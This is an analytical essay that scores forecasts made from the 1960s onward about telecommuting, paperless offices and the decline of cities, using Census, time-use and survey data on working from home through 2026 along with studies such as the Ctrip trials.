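# How well past forecasts of telecommuting and the paperless office held up

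## What was predicted, and how to score it

From the late 1960s to the 2000s, engineers, government agencies, consultants and popular writers forecast that computers and telecommunications would change office work and where people do it. Most of their predictions fall into three groups: work would move into the home, electronic records would replace paper, and distance would matter less, so cities would lose their power to attract jobs and people.

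All three forecasts were in circulation by May 1971, when Gifford Young of NASA gave a paper at a conference in New York. *Commuters -- Stay Home!* (Young, 1971) proposed that office staff work at home or in a neighbourhood centre and travel to their employer only on some days. Young thought this would "almost certainly" speed up the replacement of written records by electronic ones. He cited the science writer Arthur C. Clarke, who believed that telecommunications would bring about the death of cities, but Young himself half expected the reverse, a return to the city centre.

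Better-known versions came later. *Business Week* published its article on the office of the future in 1975, Alvin Toffler popularized the "electronic cottage" in 1980, and in the 1990s Frances Cairncross gave the claim about distance its usual name, "the death of distance". In a 1991 passage in Elon University's collection of predictions, the technology writer George Gilder looked forward to a computer on a fibre network in every home and asked, "why would anyone commute?"

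The setting explains much of the appeal. Traffic was bad and getting worse, and Young reckoned that an hour's travel each way used up more than a full working day every week. Cities were building expensive office towers (the World Trade Center, at $650 million, was to hold 50,000 workers), and he calculated that such buildings stood empty for 128 of the week's 168 hours. His argument rested on the fact that four out of five new city jobs were white-collar. In his view, office workers handle messages. They read a letter, look something up in a file, then write an answer or pass the matter on. Messages can travel by wire, so the people handling them could in principle work anywhere the wire reaches.

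At the time, a computer was a large machine that many people shared through terminals, and a terminal cost too much for most homes. The proposals therefore included neighbourhood centres, where workers from several streets could share a terminal.

The idea of telecommuting is a little older than the 1973 oil crisis. Olson, in *Introduction*, traces it to Alan Kiron, who wrote about "dominetics" in *The Washington Post* in 1969, and to the economist Frank Schiff, who was talking about "flexiplace" by about 1971. Young was warning of an energy crisis two years before the embargo. Bibby (1995), in *Teleworking*, dates the start of telecommuting to the oil crisis, with the American academic Jack Nilles offering it as an alternative to driving to work. The crisis added a public reason to care about the idea, namely fuel.

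### The terms

Telecommuting means that an employee works from home or a nearby centre, on some or all days, instead of travelling to the usual workplace. Telework, a term common in Europe, is broader and covers work done away from the employer's premises using telecommunications. It can include freelancers, travelling salespeople and staff in a company's remote call centre. A telework centre is a shared or company office near workers' homes, meant to let them commute less without working from home.

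These distinctions make a large difference to the counts. Bibby reports an estimate by the German analysts Empirica of about 560,000 teleworkers in the United Kingdom in 1994. The figure drops to about 130,000 if only those who telework entirely from home are counted. There was also no standard definition. Anne de Beer and Gerard Blanc compared about 50 definitions, according to OIT's *Trabajo a distancia* (1992), the Spanish edition of a digest from the International Labour Organization. A forecast made under a wide definition can look badly wrong against a narrow count, so the fair check is against a count that uses the forecaster's own definition, where that definition can be identified.

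Technical potential is the share of jobs or trips that could be replaced if everyone able to switch did so. Adoption is the share that does switch, and how often. In an insurance office with 100 clerks, 60 might be able to work at home. If ten of them do so one day in five, the technical potential is 60 per cent, the adoption rate is 10 per cent of clerks, and the office has moved 2 per cent of its working days. All three figures are correct, but a careless writer could present any of them as "the share of work that is going home". In *Overestimation Reduction in Forecasting Telecommuting as a TDM Policy*, the transport researcher Gil Tal argues that first forecasts of a new travel policy lean towards the largest figure. Tal says they describe the achievable benefits and only briefly caution about the limits, because nobody yet has data on them.

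A new technology is a substitute for an old one if people use the old one less as a result, and a complement if they use it more. E-mail is a substitute for paper when it replaces a letter, but a complement when six people print a forty-page attachment. A video call may save a trip, or it may win a client whom somebody then has to visit. Forecasts of empty roads and paperless offices assume that substitution is the larger effect. *Beyond Telecommuting* recounts that Ilan Salomon, a transport researcher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had disputed that assumption for travel since the early 1980s.

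### Four marks for each forecast

A forecast can be right about one thing and badly wrong about another, so a single verdict of true or false wastes most of the evidence. Each forecast here gets four separate marks:

- **Direction:** did the thing move the way the forecaster said?
- **Size:** did it move by about as much?
- **Date:** did it happen about when the forecaster said?
- **Consequences:** did the effects that the forecaster attached to it follow?

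Direction is the easiest part of a forecast to get right. Working from home by computer started close to zero, so it could hardly do anything but grow. Paper consumption and city populations could have risen or fallen, so correctly predicting their direction deserves more credit.

For size, the test needs something to compare with. The no-change baseline is the forecast that the latest known value will persist. It takes no skill and no theory. Where numbers exist, the comparison is a ratio of two errors:

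|forecast − outcome| ÷ |latest known value − outcome|

A ratio below 1 means the forecast came closer to the actual outcome than the baseline, which assumes that nothing changes, and a ratio above 1 means the baseline came closer.

An invented example shows how one forecast can score differently on direction, size, date and consequence. In 1975 a consultant notes that 2 per cent of a country's office staff work mainly from home. She predicts that the share will reach 30 per cent by 1990 and that rush-hour traffic will fall by a fifth as a result. In 1990 the share is 4 per cent. It reaches 30 per cent in 2022, when rush-hour traffic is as heavy as ever. She was right about the direction but wrong about the consequence, and her date was 32 years too early. Her error on size in 1990 was 26 points, 13 times the 2-point error of a baseline that assumed no change. It would be one-sided to call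 the forecast a complete failure in 1990 or a complete success in 2022. Still, a company that sold its offices in 1975 on her advice would have acted decades too early.

The size mark is based on the outcome at the date the forecaster named, since a forecast with unlimited time to come true can hardly fail. If the forecaster named no date, the size mark is based on the outcome up to 2026, and the date mark stays blank. A conditional forecast remains untested if its condition was never met. Part of Young's paper, for example, predicted a return to the city if a law made employers pay staff for their travelling time, but no such law followed.

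Forecasters had their highest hopes for the consequences of telecommuting. Nilles and his colleagues expected shorter commutes to give people more time with their families and let more of them walk or cycle to work. Government Executive (2015) presented this prediction alongside the complaint that working from home keeps employees on call at all hours. Toffler expected steadier communities and a revival of churches and clubs. Winner (2001), in *Whatever Happened to the Electronic Cottage?*, found some of this in New York's Hudson Valley, where he lived and where small firms and part-time telecommuters had settled in the villages. In Silicon Valley, which had more of the equipment than anywhere else, he found people driving up to three hours each way to work because they could not afford to live closer. These are one observer's anecdotes, but they show that a technology can spread without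 bringing the promised way of life.

### Checking the record

Before scoring a forecast, one has to establish that somebody made it and what it said, which is harder than it looks. At a 1991 conference on telecommuting, Salomon took a published forecast that telecommuting might replace 12 per cent of all trips and looked up the three sources it cited. One contained no explicit forecast of trips replaced. Another relied on three further studies, at least one of which also gave no number, and it included important qualifications that the later forecast had dropped. Mokhtarian (1996) recounts this in *The information highway* but does not say what the third source contained. Her account is specific, but it is second-hand and sympathetic, as she was Salomon's colleague and shared his doubts. The three citations largely did not provide the independent support they appeared to, which is a common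 failing.

Productivity claims had the same problem. Nilles gave a speech at that conference speculating about where the often-repeated figure of a 20 per cent gain had come from. Salomon later tried and failed to trace a brochure's claim of 200 per cent, and Mokhtarian wondered whether someone had lost the decimal point from "20.0". Nilles had himself helped spread the 20 per cent figure. In the 1980s he reported in *Commentary* gains of at least 20 per cent in every case that his fellow contributors described. He also noted that the workers were volunteers and that the longest trial had run for about eight months, but these caveats were repeated less often than the figure.

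Readers can also mistake a sound figure for a forecast. Mokhtarian and her colleagues found that telecommuters in two careful American trials travelled 75 per cent less on the days when they stayed at home. One of the paper's reviewers read this as a forecast that travel as a whole would fall by three quarters, and objected that nobody could believe such a claim. The reviewer was right that the claim was unbelievable, but the researchers had not made it. They estimated that 6 per cent of California's workforce was telecommuting in 1991, for 1.2 days a week on average, and that this saved about half of one per cent of the distance driven in the state. In an example from Tal, a forecaster named Obermann calculated an upper limit for telecommuting and called it "not so much forecast as a statement of potential". Later forecasts adopted the method but often left out the warning.

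Writers on telework often repeat that the American telephone company AT&T predicted in 1971 that all Americans would be working from home by 1990. No original report, speech or advertisement containing the forecast has turned up. Someone at AT&T may still have said it, and the company had a motive. Craipeau (2010), in *Télétravail*, observes that telephone operators promoted telework to build demand for their networks. She also credits AT&T with inventing telework, but she cites no source for this and dates the concept to 1976, five years after the supposed forecast.

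Evidence from 1971 makes the claim look doubtful. Young, reviewing the subject that May, wrote that the few significant evaluations in print "have not presented quantitative projections". The largest figure he could find was a National Academy of Engineering estimate of technical potential, which added up to about 16.6 million workers, or about half of the country's white-collar workforce. The claim's "all Americans" would also have to include farmers, nurses and steelworkers. Perhaps writers copying one another turned a remark about what telephone lines would make possible into a prediction, though this is a guess. Without an original, we have no wording to judge, so the claim should not count for or against the forecasters of its time.

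The record of past forecasts is biased because people quote bold forecasts and forget dull ones. Someone who predicted in 1975 that most clerks would still be taking the train to work in 1990 would have been right, but the forecast would have been easy to forget. People also forget the cautious forecasts of famous forecasters. Most histories present Nilles as the prophet of telecommuting, but he recalled in the 1980s that his group first thought working from home would not attract many people, because they would miss the company of the office.

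Which old forecasts get revisited depends on when people look. Forester (1992), in *Megatrends or Megamistakes?*, looked for failures when home working was rare, and found plenty; he called the paperless office one of the funniest predictions ever made about computers. After 2020, writers looked for people who had been right. Daniels (2021), in *An economist predicted work from home in 1979. Here’s what he expected*, returned to a newspaper article in which Schiff had already answered the objection that managers could not tell whether people at home were working. Route Fifty selected predictions for their boldness, as the title of *50 years of bold predictions about remote work* shows. So when *Technological change and social forecasting* (1998) concludes that forecasts of telecommuting have typically overestimated adoption, the finding covers only the forecasts that survived in print. It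 may well hold for the rest, but nobody can count those. The percentage of famous forecasts that failed would therefore mean very little. Comparing forecasts that used different methods on the same question is safer, although it does not remove the selection problem.

Sceptics' forecasts need to be scored the same way, since their misses are also easy to forget. In another entry at Elon University, from 1995, the writer Clifford Stoll doubted that "minions working from home" would replace offices. Forester, who was quick to spot other people's mistakes, called home banking a flop and home shopping a miserable failure, and listed electronic mail among technologies that had been slow to catch on.

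## How many people came to work from home

American surveys for 2025 put the share of people working from home at 12.9, 22.4 or 35 per cent. All three figures can be right, because each survey counts something different.

### The main series

The longest series comes from the US Census Bureau, which counts people who work mainly from home. *Measuring the measurable* (Mokhtarian, Salomon and Choo, 2005) gives a share of 3 per cent for both 1990 and 2000, so home working grew no faster than employment in the decade when the web arrived. The share was 5.7 per cent in 2019, and the Census Bureau put it at 17.9 per cent in 2021. *Where Americans are still working from home* (Founder Reports, 2026) gives 13.8 per cent for 2023, 13.3 per cent for 2024 and 12.9 per cent for 2025. *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) uses a narrower measure, the share of employees who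 worked from home three or more days a week. That share rose from 0.75 per cent in 1980 to 2.4 per cent by 2010 and 4.0 per cent by 2018. Including the self-employed, who work from home much more often, would raise all three figures.

These are one-year figures. The Census Bureau also publishes five-year averages, which are still rising because each new edition drops a year from before the pandemic and adds one from after it. A reader who looks only at the averages will think working from home is growing.

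Interviewers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics telephone people and go through what they did the day before, hour by hour. The bureau's *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that 34.9 per cent of full-time workers did some work at home on the days they worked in 2025. Allwork.Space's *More Americans Worked From Home in 2025 Despite Return to Office Push* (2026) gives 33.4 per cent for 2024. The small rise deserves little weight because the bureau interviewed only about 6,100 people and a government shutdown left six weeks of the autumn without diaries.

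A third measure is the share of paid full days worked at home. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis have tracked it since May 2020 with a monthly online survey. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 26 per cent for July 2026. For earlier years, *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) uses time-use diaries, which show less than half of one per cent in 1965 and about 7 per cent in 2019.

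| What the survey counts | Before the pandemic | After it began | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working mainly from home | 3% (1990 and 2000), 5.7% (2019) | 17.9% (2021) | 12.9% (2025) |
| People doing any work at home on a day they worked | 24% (2019) | 34% (2022) | 35% (2025) |
| Full paid days worked at home | 7% (2019) | 28% (June 2023) | about 26% (July 2026) |

The middle row covers all workers, and its earlier figures come from Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive*.

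*Working from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2022) reports an international survey in which the average time worked from home ranged from half a day a week in South Korea to 2.6 days in the country with the highest average. South Korea had fast internet connections, so a lack of equipment cannot be the main reason for its low figure.

### Why the figures disagree

The Census question asks how a person usually got to work last week and allows only one answer, the means of transport used for most of the distance. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, point out that someone who works at home four days and drives to the office on the fifth should answer "driving". The question therefore misses most people who split their week between home and the office, and counts almost exclusively those who never go in.

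The monthly survey gives different figures for working from home depending on what is counted. In the year to August 2026, 12 per cent of full-time employees worked entirely at home, 26 per cent split their week and 62 per cent worked entirely on site. The share working from home is therefore 12 per cent if it includes only people who never go in, or 38 per cent if it includes everyone with at least one day at home. If those who split their week spend half of it at home, 25 per cent of all working days are worked at home.

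The time-use survey uses a broader definition of work at home, which includes even an hour of e-mail after a day in the office. Full-time workers who did any work at home averaged only 5.35 hours of it that day. The 22.4 per cent figure comes from the government's monthly labour force survey, which asks whether people teleworked or worked at home for pay at any time in the previous week. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status*, 10.5 per cent did so for all their hours.

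Buckman and colleagues tried to reconcile the main American sources, whose headline figures for 2023 and 2024 ranged from about 15 per cent to 35 or more. When they compared only workers of similar age and earnings, and measured only the share of working time spent at home, the range for 2024 narrowed to between 18 and 28 per cent. Question wording explained some of the remaining gap. In October 2023 they asked some of their own respondents the labour force survey's question and others a modified version, which asked about work "for your job" instead of "for pay" and counted a friend's house or a coffee shop as home. The modified version raised the estimated share of hours worked at home by 3 percentage points. *Measuring Trends in Work from Home* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) compared six surveys and found that the self-employed accounted for most of the remaining disagreement.

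Two further sources measure office attendance instead of using questionnaires. Kastle, which runs entry systems for office buildings, recorded 45 per cent fewer people swiping in during December 2024 than in early February 2020. Placer.ai, which tracks mobile phones, found 28 per cent fewer office visits in October 2024 than in January 2020. Falls of this size are consistent with people working from home on about a quarter of all working days, since jobs that can be done at home are concentrated in offices.

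Estimates from the 1990s also varied with the definition of a telecommuter. Mokhtarian and colleagues found estimates of the number of American telecommuters in 1997 that ranged from 3.6 million to 11.1 million. The low figure covered employees with a formal arrangement to work at home for pay. The high figure came from a market research survey that included anybody who worked at home during business hours at least one day a month. The survey's director told a researcher that 44 per cent of the employees he had counted as telecommuters in 1992 were moonlighters, many of whom may have worked at home only on their second job. The survey's 1998 total of 15.7 million included 4.3 million informal part-timers, mostly retirees and homemakers. A trade association's surveys estimated 19.6 million telecommuters for 1999 and 10.3 million for 2000, after it had narrowed its definition.

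Estimates of growth in telecommuting depended on the data series. In the market research figures, the number of telecommuters had grown by about 20 per cent a year since 1988, while the Census share had not changed in ten years. After removing the worst inconsistencies, Mokhtarian and colleagues concluded that the number had stayed around 10 or 11 million from 1997 to 2001, and they wondered whether it had reached its natural level. The Census share, however, left out people who worked from home one day a week. According to the World Economic Forum's *Work from home* (2021), most of the growth in the European Union before the pandemic was among people who worked from home only sometimes.

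### Why growth was so slow before 2020

For most of the period, poor equipment is a good explanation for why few people worked from home. Barrero and colleagues recall that working from home in the 1970s often meant a briefcase full of paper, and in the 1990s phone calls and floppy disks. Zoom, Slack and Dropbox did not exist in 2000, and by their figures no American homes had broadband. By 2018 more than 70 per cent of adults had it. Yet in 2019 people worked only 7 per cent of full days at home. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Work from Home*, found that an industry's potential for home working was only weakly related to its actual home working before the pandemic.

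Employers also had encouraging evidence from a randomized trial at the Chinese travel company Ctrip, which Bloom, Liang, Roberts and Ying reported in 2015 in *Does Working from Home Work?* The trial involved 249 call-centre employees who had volunteered and met conditions such as having a room to work in. The company let those with even-numbered birthdays work at home four days out of five for nine months, while the rest stayed in the office. The home group's performance rose by 13 per cent, and its members were half as likely to quit. According to Barrero and colleagues, nearly a third of the performance gain came from handling more calls per minute and the rest from taking fewer breaks.

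Everyone compared in the Ctrip study had volunteered, which rules out the simplest objection to older productivity claims, that keener workers had chosen to go home. But the study tested people who answered calls alone and whose output a computer could count. It also found a drawback. Home workers' chance of promotion roughly halved, both at Ctrip and in an American study of call centres, according to a column in the Anchorage Daily News (2021).

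That American study suggests that managers' doubts were not just prejudice. In *Working Remotely*, Emanuel and Harrington examined the call centres of a large company that had hired 344 remote workers and 1,621 on-site workers before the pandemic. Even with calls routed at random from the same queue, the remote staff answered 11 per cent fewer per hour. Yet when on-site employees switched to working from home, they answered about 7.5 per cent more calls per hour. The most likely explanation for both results is that remote jobs attracted slower workers. Promotion prospects may be the reason, since 23 per cent of on-site staff were promoted within their first year, against 10 per cent of remote staff, which gave ambitious applicants good reason to choose the office. So a company could gain by sending its existing staff home and still lose by advertising remote jobs.

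Barrero and colleagues blame three further obstacles. Trying remote work cost money, firms tended to underrate it, and it worked badly for any one firm while its customers and suppliers stayed in their offices, which a single manager could do little to change.

### Why the jump lasted

In May 2020, Americans worked about 61 per cent of paid full days at home. The share had fallen to 45 per cent by March 2021, but it never went back to near its earlier level of 7 per cent. The initial rise is easy to explain because governments ordered many people to stay home, but it is harder to explain why so many kept working there after the orders ended.

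Barrero and colleagues answer it with a model of a firm choosing between office work and remote work. A simplified version needs two quantities. Let C be the one-off cost of setting up remote work, and G the total gain that the firm expects from it afterwards, compared with office work. Before the pandemic, the firm switches only if

G > C.

Lockdowns make it switch anyway, so it pays C. When they end, that money is gone whatever the firm does next, and it keeps remote work if

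G > 0.

Every firm with a gain between zero and C now continues an arrangement it would not have chosen on its own. The average worker in the survey had spent 15 hours and $561 setting up at home, and employers had also paid for their own systems.

The forced trial also changed what firms believed about remote work. It may suit some firms well and others badly, and firms may not know which until they try it. If so, a forced trial increases the total amount of remote work even if expectations were right on average, because the firms it suits stay remote and the others return to the office. The increase is larger if firms were too pessimistic beforehand. The survey supports this account, because people reported on average that working at home had gone better than they expected. Barrero and colleagues also found that the more it exceeded expectations, the more home days employers planned to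 allow.

Other changes raised G itself. About two-thirds of respondents said that people they knew had come to view working from home more favourably, and less than 7 per cent reported the opposite, so the stigma fell. Tools also improved. The share of new American patent applications concerned with remote work more than doubled between January and September 2020. Each firm that stayed partly remote also made it easier for others to do so. A law firm, for example, loses less by working remotely if its clients do the same.

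The 2021 paper listed fear of crowds and infection as another reason. It was probably a minor one, since weekly Covid deaths in the United States had fallen to comparatively low levels by spring 2022, but people still worked 28 per cent of days at home in June 2023.

Much of this evidence comes from workers rating their own productivity, and people who enjoy working at home have a reason to rate themselves generously. Comparing places gives better evidence. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, found that workers who had lived through lockdowns still did 43 per cent more home working through 2023, a difference of about half a day a week. The effect grew with exposure to lockdown, as one would expect if the forced trial had caused the lasting change.

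Employers' choices also mattered. Barrero and colleagues cite a study of American job advertisements for engineers at car manufacturers. Almost none offered remote work in 2019. By 2022 the share that did was zero at Tesla, 8 per cent at Ford, 23 per cent at General Motors and 45 per cent at Honda, though the work was broadly similar.

A second randomized trial helps explain why so many firms settled on hybrid work. Ctrip, by then renamed Trip.com, ran it in 2021 and 2022 with 1,612 graduate employees in jobs such as engineering, marketing and finance. Half of them, again chosen by birthday, could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays for six months. Bloom, Han and Liang reported in 2024 that resignations fell by a third, while performance reviews and promotions over the next two years did not differ between the two groups. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6 per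 cent on average, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1 per cent. The hybrid week saved the company the expense of replacing people, apparently without the promotion penalty found in the earlier trial. However, both trials took place at the same company, whose founder was unusually interested in such experiments.

### The forecast that a fifth of days would stay at home

Barrero and colleagues also made a forecast that can be checked against what happened. From July 2020 they asked employees how many days a week their employer planned for them to work at home "after COVID". They counted each day as 20 per cent of the working week, and entered zero for anyone whose employer had announced no plan. The average was 21.3 per cent. Roughly half of employees could work from home, and employers planned about two days a week for them.

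The published figure changed a little between versions. Barrero and colleagues gave 20 per cent in October 2020 and 22 per cent in January 2021, and the April 2021 paper returned to 20 per cent. Davis (2021) gave a range of 20 to 25 per cent in slides from that July.

The forecast got the direction right. It predicted that home working would fall a long way from its pandemic level but remain far above its pre-pandemic level. Neither was obvious beforehand. In 2020 the head of Netflix said he could see no positives in home working.

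The forecast of how much home working would last was good, but too low. It predicted 20 per cent, and the outcome in June 2023 was 28 per cent, a miss of 8 points. The no-change baseline, the 45 per cent of March 2021, missed by 17 points, so the forecast's error was 0.47 times the baseline's. A forecast of a full return to 5 per cent, the level assumed to be normal, would have missed by 23 points. That level was also too low, since time diaries later gave about 7 per cent for 2019. The prediction that home working would settle at four times its old level was almost exactly right, because the old level and the new one were both underestimated by a similar proportion.

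Different definitions may explain part of the remaining gap. The forecast excluded the self-employed, while the survey's figure includes them. Buckman and colleagues' count from time diaries, which also excludes the self-employed, gives 19.8 per cent of full workdays in 2023, almost exactly the forecast.

**Date:** right. The question referred to 2022 and later, and the share has stayed within a few points of its 2023 level since then.

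It is still unclear whether the paper was right about the consequences of working from home. It expected a productivity gain of nearly 5 per cent, mostly from saved commuting time, which ordinary productivity statistics do not record. But in a Census Bureau survey described in *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), 7 per cent of businesses found on-site work more productive and 2 per cent found home working more productive. The prediction about spending in city centres belongs with the forecasts about cities.

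Executives' forecasts were lower. Their answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of American firms implied in May 2020 that 18 per cent of days would be worked from home, and in February 2021 that 15 per cent would be. When the same survey asked about actual working arrangements in November 2024, the figure was 20 per cent. Executives had underestimated home working at their own firms, and their later forecast was further off than their earlier one.

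### What return-to-office orders have done

Since then many large employers have ordered staff back, and President Trump has ordered back federal employees, but the national totals have hardly moved. The Census share fell by 0.9 points between 2023 and 2025, about a ninth of what it had gained since 2019. *The Great Shift to Remote Work Has Hit a New Normal* (Fox, 2025) reports that the share of full days worked from home averaged 27.9 per cent in the first eight months of 2024 and 27.7 per cent in the same months of 2025. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) gives monthly values between 24.5 and 27.3 per cent from November 2025 to March 2026. The share may therefore have slipped a little, but the monthly values vary too much for any single one to be strong evidence.

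The decline is clearer among people with the most education. Those with graduate degrees worked 36.0 per cent of their days at home in 2024 and 32.7 per cent in the first part of 2026. Among people with no education beyond high school, the share fell from 20.3 to 19.1 per cent. Return-to-office orders would produce this pattern, since they apply mainly to office staff, but so might a change in who is hiring, and none of these surveys separates the two effects.

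The effect may be small partly because many employers don't check attendance. In the Census Bureau's business survey, 70 per cent of firms did not track the days that employees spent in the office. The return-to-office orders that make the news also don't represent employers in general. Businesses in the survey expected about as much home working in five years' time as they had then.

### What would have happened without the pandemic

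The trend before Covid gives some idea of how common working from home would be in 2026 without the pandemic. The share of full workdays done at home rose from about 0.4 per cent in 1965 to about 7 per cent in 2019. If it had kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would now be about 8 per cent and would not reach 26 per cent until the second half of the 22nd century. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each year, roughly 5.4, it would now be about 10 per cent and would reach 26 per cent in the 2040s. Barrero and colleagues estimate that the pandemic brought almost 40 years of growth at once.

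These dates are too far apart to be of much use as forecasts. The estimates for 2026 are much closer together, and both imply that the pandemic caused most of the rise. In the revised version of the 2021 paper, Barrero and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method, a model fitted to more than 250,000 survey responses. They estimate that forced experimentation accounts for over 90 per cent of the increase since 2019.

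Even without the pandemic, working from home might have grown faster after 2019 than the earlier trend implied. Good video calls and shared documents were only a few years old in 2019, and firms might have gradually discovered their value, with each firm's decision making the next one's easier. A trend that began long before these tools existed could miss such a change. But the results of the Ctrip trial had been public for five years by then without leading to rapid adoption, and firms would still have needed their customers and suppliers to change at the same time.

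The year in which a forecast is scored matters most when the forecaster named no date. An undated forecast from the 1970s that a quarter of office work would move into the home would have looked badly wrong in 2019. It looks fairly good now because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which was not part of the forecaster's reasoning.

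## Forecasts that counted the jobs that could be done from home

The first people to quantify telecommuting had no telecommuters to study, so they used occupational statistics and travel surveys. They counted the jobs that consisted of handling information, worked out how much travel those jobs caused, and treated it as travel that telecommunications could replace.

### The calculation

In its simplest form the forecast is a product of two shares:

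travel replaced = commuting's share of all travel × share of jobs that handle information

Suppose commuting makes up 30 per cent of driving in a city and half of the jobs there involve handling information. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.5 attributes 15 per cent of driving to commutes for those jobs.

A more detailed version gives each occupation a coefficient, the fraction of its commuting that telecommunications could replace. Suppose clerks do 20 per cent of the city's commuting and have a coefficient of 0.8, managers and professionals do 30 per cent and have a coefficient of 0.4, and everyone else has a coefficient of zero. The replaceable share of commuting is then (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.28. If commuting makes up 30 per cent of all driving, the replaceable share of driving is 0.3 × 0.28, or 8.4 per cent.

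Both versions measure technical potential and leave out adoption, so they in effect assume that everyone who can telecommute does so every day. If one in five of those workers telecommuted two days out of five, the 8.4 per cent would fall to under 0.7 per cent.

### Where the coefficients came from

The National Academy of Engineering made an early forecast of this kind in 1969. According to Tal, it took the share of trips made to earn a living from an unpublished work of 1955, then multiplied the number of commuting trips by a coefficient for each occupation. It had no data on who could telecommute, so it assumed two sets of coefficients, one representing "extreme optimism" and the other half as large. Halving every coefficient halves the result, so the gap between the two results didn't show how wrong either might be.

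The academy's estimate of 16.6 million workers was a little over a fifth of the roughly 78 million Americans who had jobs at the time. Taken as a forecast for 2000, that fifth was much too high. Even a fairly generous count of 10 or 11 million telecommuters was only about 8 per cent of workers, which makes the error about 1.7 times that of forecasting no telecommuting at all. The same fifth was close to the figure for 2025, when 22.4 per cent of people at work did some telework. That match is largely luck, because office jobs now make up a larger share of employment than they did in 1969.

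Richard Harkness of the Stanford Research Institute used the academy's numbers in 1977, but he attached conditions to his results. *Telecommunications/transportation substitution and energy conservation Part 2* (Kraemer and King, 1982) quotes his estimate that the country might save roughly $30 billion on freeways if teleworkers filled all of the about 12 million office jobs expected to be added in its 50 largest cities by 2000. Telework did not grow nearly that much, so the forecast remains untested. Harkness added that there were arguments on both sides and that only practical trials were likely to settle them. He had chosen not to concentrate on telework in his 1973 dissertation because he thought it less likely than other changes.

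Two more reports reused the 1969 coefficients. Tyler, Elton and Cook applied them to energy savings in 1977. Obermann used them in 1978 for the National Transportation Policy Study Commission to find the upper limit, which he was careful to call a statement of potential. By 1980, four reports from four institutions had drawn on numbers that the academy had assumed.

In the 1980s forecasters began to offer several scenarios instead of one figure. In the examples Tal describes, including one by Nilles from 1983, the scenarios differed in how fast people would take up telecommuting. These forecasters still assumed that everyone who technically could telecommute would probably do so once conditions allowed, so they treated the old upper limit as the level telecommuting would eventually reach.

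Sceptics had little influence on the numbers because they produced none themselves, so an official who needed a figure for a plan had to take it from the optimists. For example, a writer named Mitchell argued in 1970 that urban transport "must look elsewhere for solutions to its congestion problems". He was largely right, but he offered no model.

### Nilles and the insurance company

Nilles's group at the University of Southern California began its research in 1973 and studied an insurance company in Los Angeles. The plan, according to Government Executive's *The Invention of Telecommuting*, was to split a firm into satellite offices. Clerical workers would receive and complete their assignments at the office nearest their home. The firm could either redesign jobs so that each office could do its work alone, or build a communications system good enough for staff in different offices to work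 as if they shared a building.

A satellite office shortens a commute but doesn't eliminate it. If a clerk's round trip falls from 21 miles to 7, telecommuting saves two-thirds of the distance, so the job-counting formula needs an additional factor of two-thirds.

Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) reports the group's finding that the company's 2,048 employees travelled 21.4 miles a day on average, and its top executives 33.2. Counting jobs alone can therefore understate the travel involved, if the people who could telecommute live further out than the rest. Together the employees reportedly drove 12.4 million miles a year, at a cost of about $2.7 million. That mileage is probably at least a tenth too high, since, given the daily average, it implies that each person commuted 283 days a year.

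Toffler suggested that the company could have used this money to hire nearly 300 more people, but most of it was spent by employees, who paid for their own petrol. The company did pay downtown staff $520 a year more than the going rate in the suburbs, or about $1.1 million in total if everyone received it. To recover even this sum, it would have had to pay people less when they moved to a satellite office, and Kraemer and King point out that formal salary scales stopped managers from paying teleworkers less.

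The company also tried the arrangement. Nilles reports that the productivity of clerical workers and underwriters rose by 15 per cent in the remote office and staff turnover fell from 33 per cent to zero. No office can keep turnover at zero for long, and Nilles acknowledged that people in such trials may have worked better because somebody was taking an interest in them. Still, the test gave him evidence, which the academy had lacked, that ordinary office staff could do their jobs away from headquarters.

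His best-known national estimate was also conditional. If telecommuting had replaced 12 to 14 per cent of urban commuting in 1975, the United States would have saved about 75 million barrels of gasoline and needed no gasoline imports. Toffler introduced the estimate with "even as little as", which made 12 per cent sound easy to reach. In Census data, the share of people working mainly from home did not reach 12 per cent until the pandemic.

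### The electronic cottage

Toffler went beyond the neighbourhood office. He expected cheap equipment to move much office work, and some factory work, back into the home, where husbands, wives and perhaps children might work together as they had before the industrial revolution. But he thought many people would split their time between home and another workplace, some deals would always have to be made in person, and management problems would make the change "prolonged and, perhaps, painful".

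Toffler also counted the jobs that could be done from home, but less formally, by asking managers. The manufacturing manager of a Hewlett-Packard factory in Colorado Springs thought that 250 of its 1,000 production workers could technically work at home, along with half to three-quarters of the white-collar research staff. Toffler put the total at 35 to 50 per cent of the factory's workforce, although the manager's numbers add up to no more than about 45 per cent. An executive at Ortho Pharmaceutical in Canada said that 75 per cent of his 300 employees could work at home if the company supplied the communications technology. Toffler reasoned that if so many manufacturing employees could work at home, a considerable part of the white-collar sector could too.

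These were guesses by two managers, at different companies, about what was possible. Neither company had sent half its staff home. Toffler also cited another estimate of what was possible, a 1971 survey in which the Institute for the Future asked 150 experts which office tasks could move to the home.

Most of the dates in this part of Toffler's argument come from other people. Harvey Poppel, of the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton, expected communications to be good enough by the 1990s to encourage "a widespread practice of working at home". Hollis Vail, a consultant to the Interior Department, thought that word-processing centres could easily be in people's homes by the mid-1980s. Toffler said the key question was when telecommunications would become cheaper than commuting, but he gave no date, writing that "at some point the curves must cross."

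Nilles recalled that when his group first compared the costs in 1973, telecommuting already looked attractive to employers on cost alone. If he was right, costs favored telecommuting before Toffler's book appeared, yet very few employers responded. If he was wrong, it was most likely because he left out some of the costs of the change. Toffler's argument also relied on fuel prices rising steadily, but oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s.

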